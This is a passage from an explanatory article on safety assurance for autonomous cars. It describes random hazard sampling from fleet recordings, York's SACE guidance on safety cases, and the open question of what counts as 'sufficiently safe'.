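A fleet's recordings could provide better evidence. Engineers could draw 300 hazards at random, including those that ended without a crash, then replay each one and search for a better response than the car's. If the search never found one that was better by more than their tolerance, they could claim with 95% confidence that it would find one in fewer than 1% of the fleet's hazards. Somebody outside the planning team should identify the hazards from the raw sensor data, because the car's own list omits any it failed to notice.

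### Combining the evidence

A safety case has to connect these kinds of evidence to a claim about the car. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain how to build one in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Version 1.1 of this guidance from York, published in July, mainly revises the part on verification.

SACE applies the belief-and-reality analysis of Osborne and colleagues to every decision point. In its driving example, a car about to enter a roundabout can go or wait. If a cyclist is there, going is hazardous whether or not the car has detected the cyclist. SACE defines a hazardous scenario by the real situation and the decision, and treats the car's mistaken belief only as a possible cause. A manufacturer therefore can't remove the hazard from its list by showing that the car acted reasonably on what it believed.

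The manufacturer then writes safety requirements for the hazardous scenarios and explains how testing, formal verification or both will show that the car meets them. Under the guidance, its tests should cover enough of the requirements, operating conditions, scenarios and rare, dangerous cases. If it uses simulations, it should justify its claim that the models represent the real world. If it uses proofs, it should check whether the formal property captures the intended requirement and whether the model is accurate enough. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using formal methods with caution and alongside testing.

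Asking these questions about the truck at the T-junction would reveal much that the 100% figure does not show. An assessor would ask why testing one truck speed is enough, what happens if a cyclist is in the escape path, and whether real tyres behave like the simulated ones. A proof that the car always keeps a fallback could support the same safety case, but the assessor would then ask about objects the sensors miss.

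Crash rates are harder to fit into SACE, because it covers the work done before a system enters service and leaves monitoring during service to other processes. A manufacturer could use road data from an earlier version to help show that its simulations are realistic, but it would have to explain why evidence about the old software applies to the new version.

SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input. It notes that the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and something safer than the average driver. None won a majority. SACE also mentions judging cars in specific scenarios instead of by overall performance, which should help distribute risk more fairly. An excellent record on motorways would then not make up for poor responses to children in the road.

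As in the robot study by Osborne and colleagues, though, the analysis of decisions doesn't rank the safe options. A manufacturer that wanted to claim its system chooses the best response would have to add that claim to the safety case and support it with a cost function, a list of alternatives and the results of a serious search for a better response.
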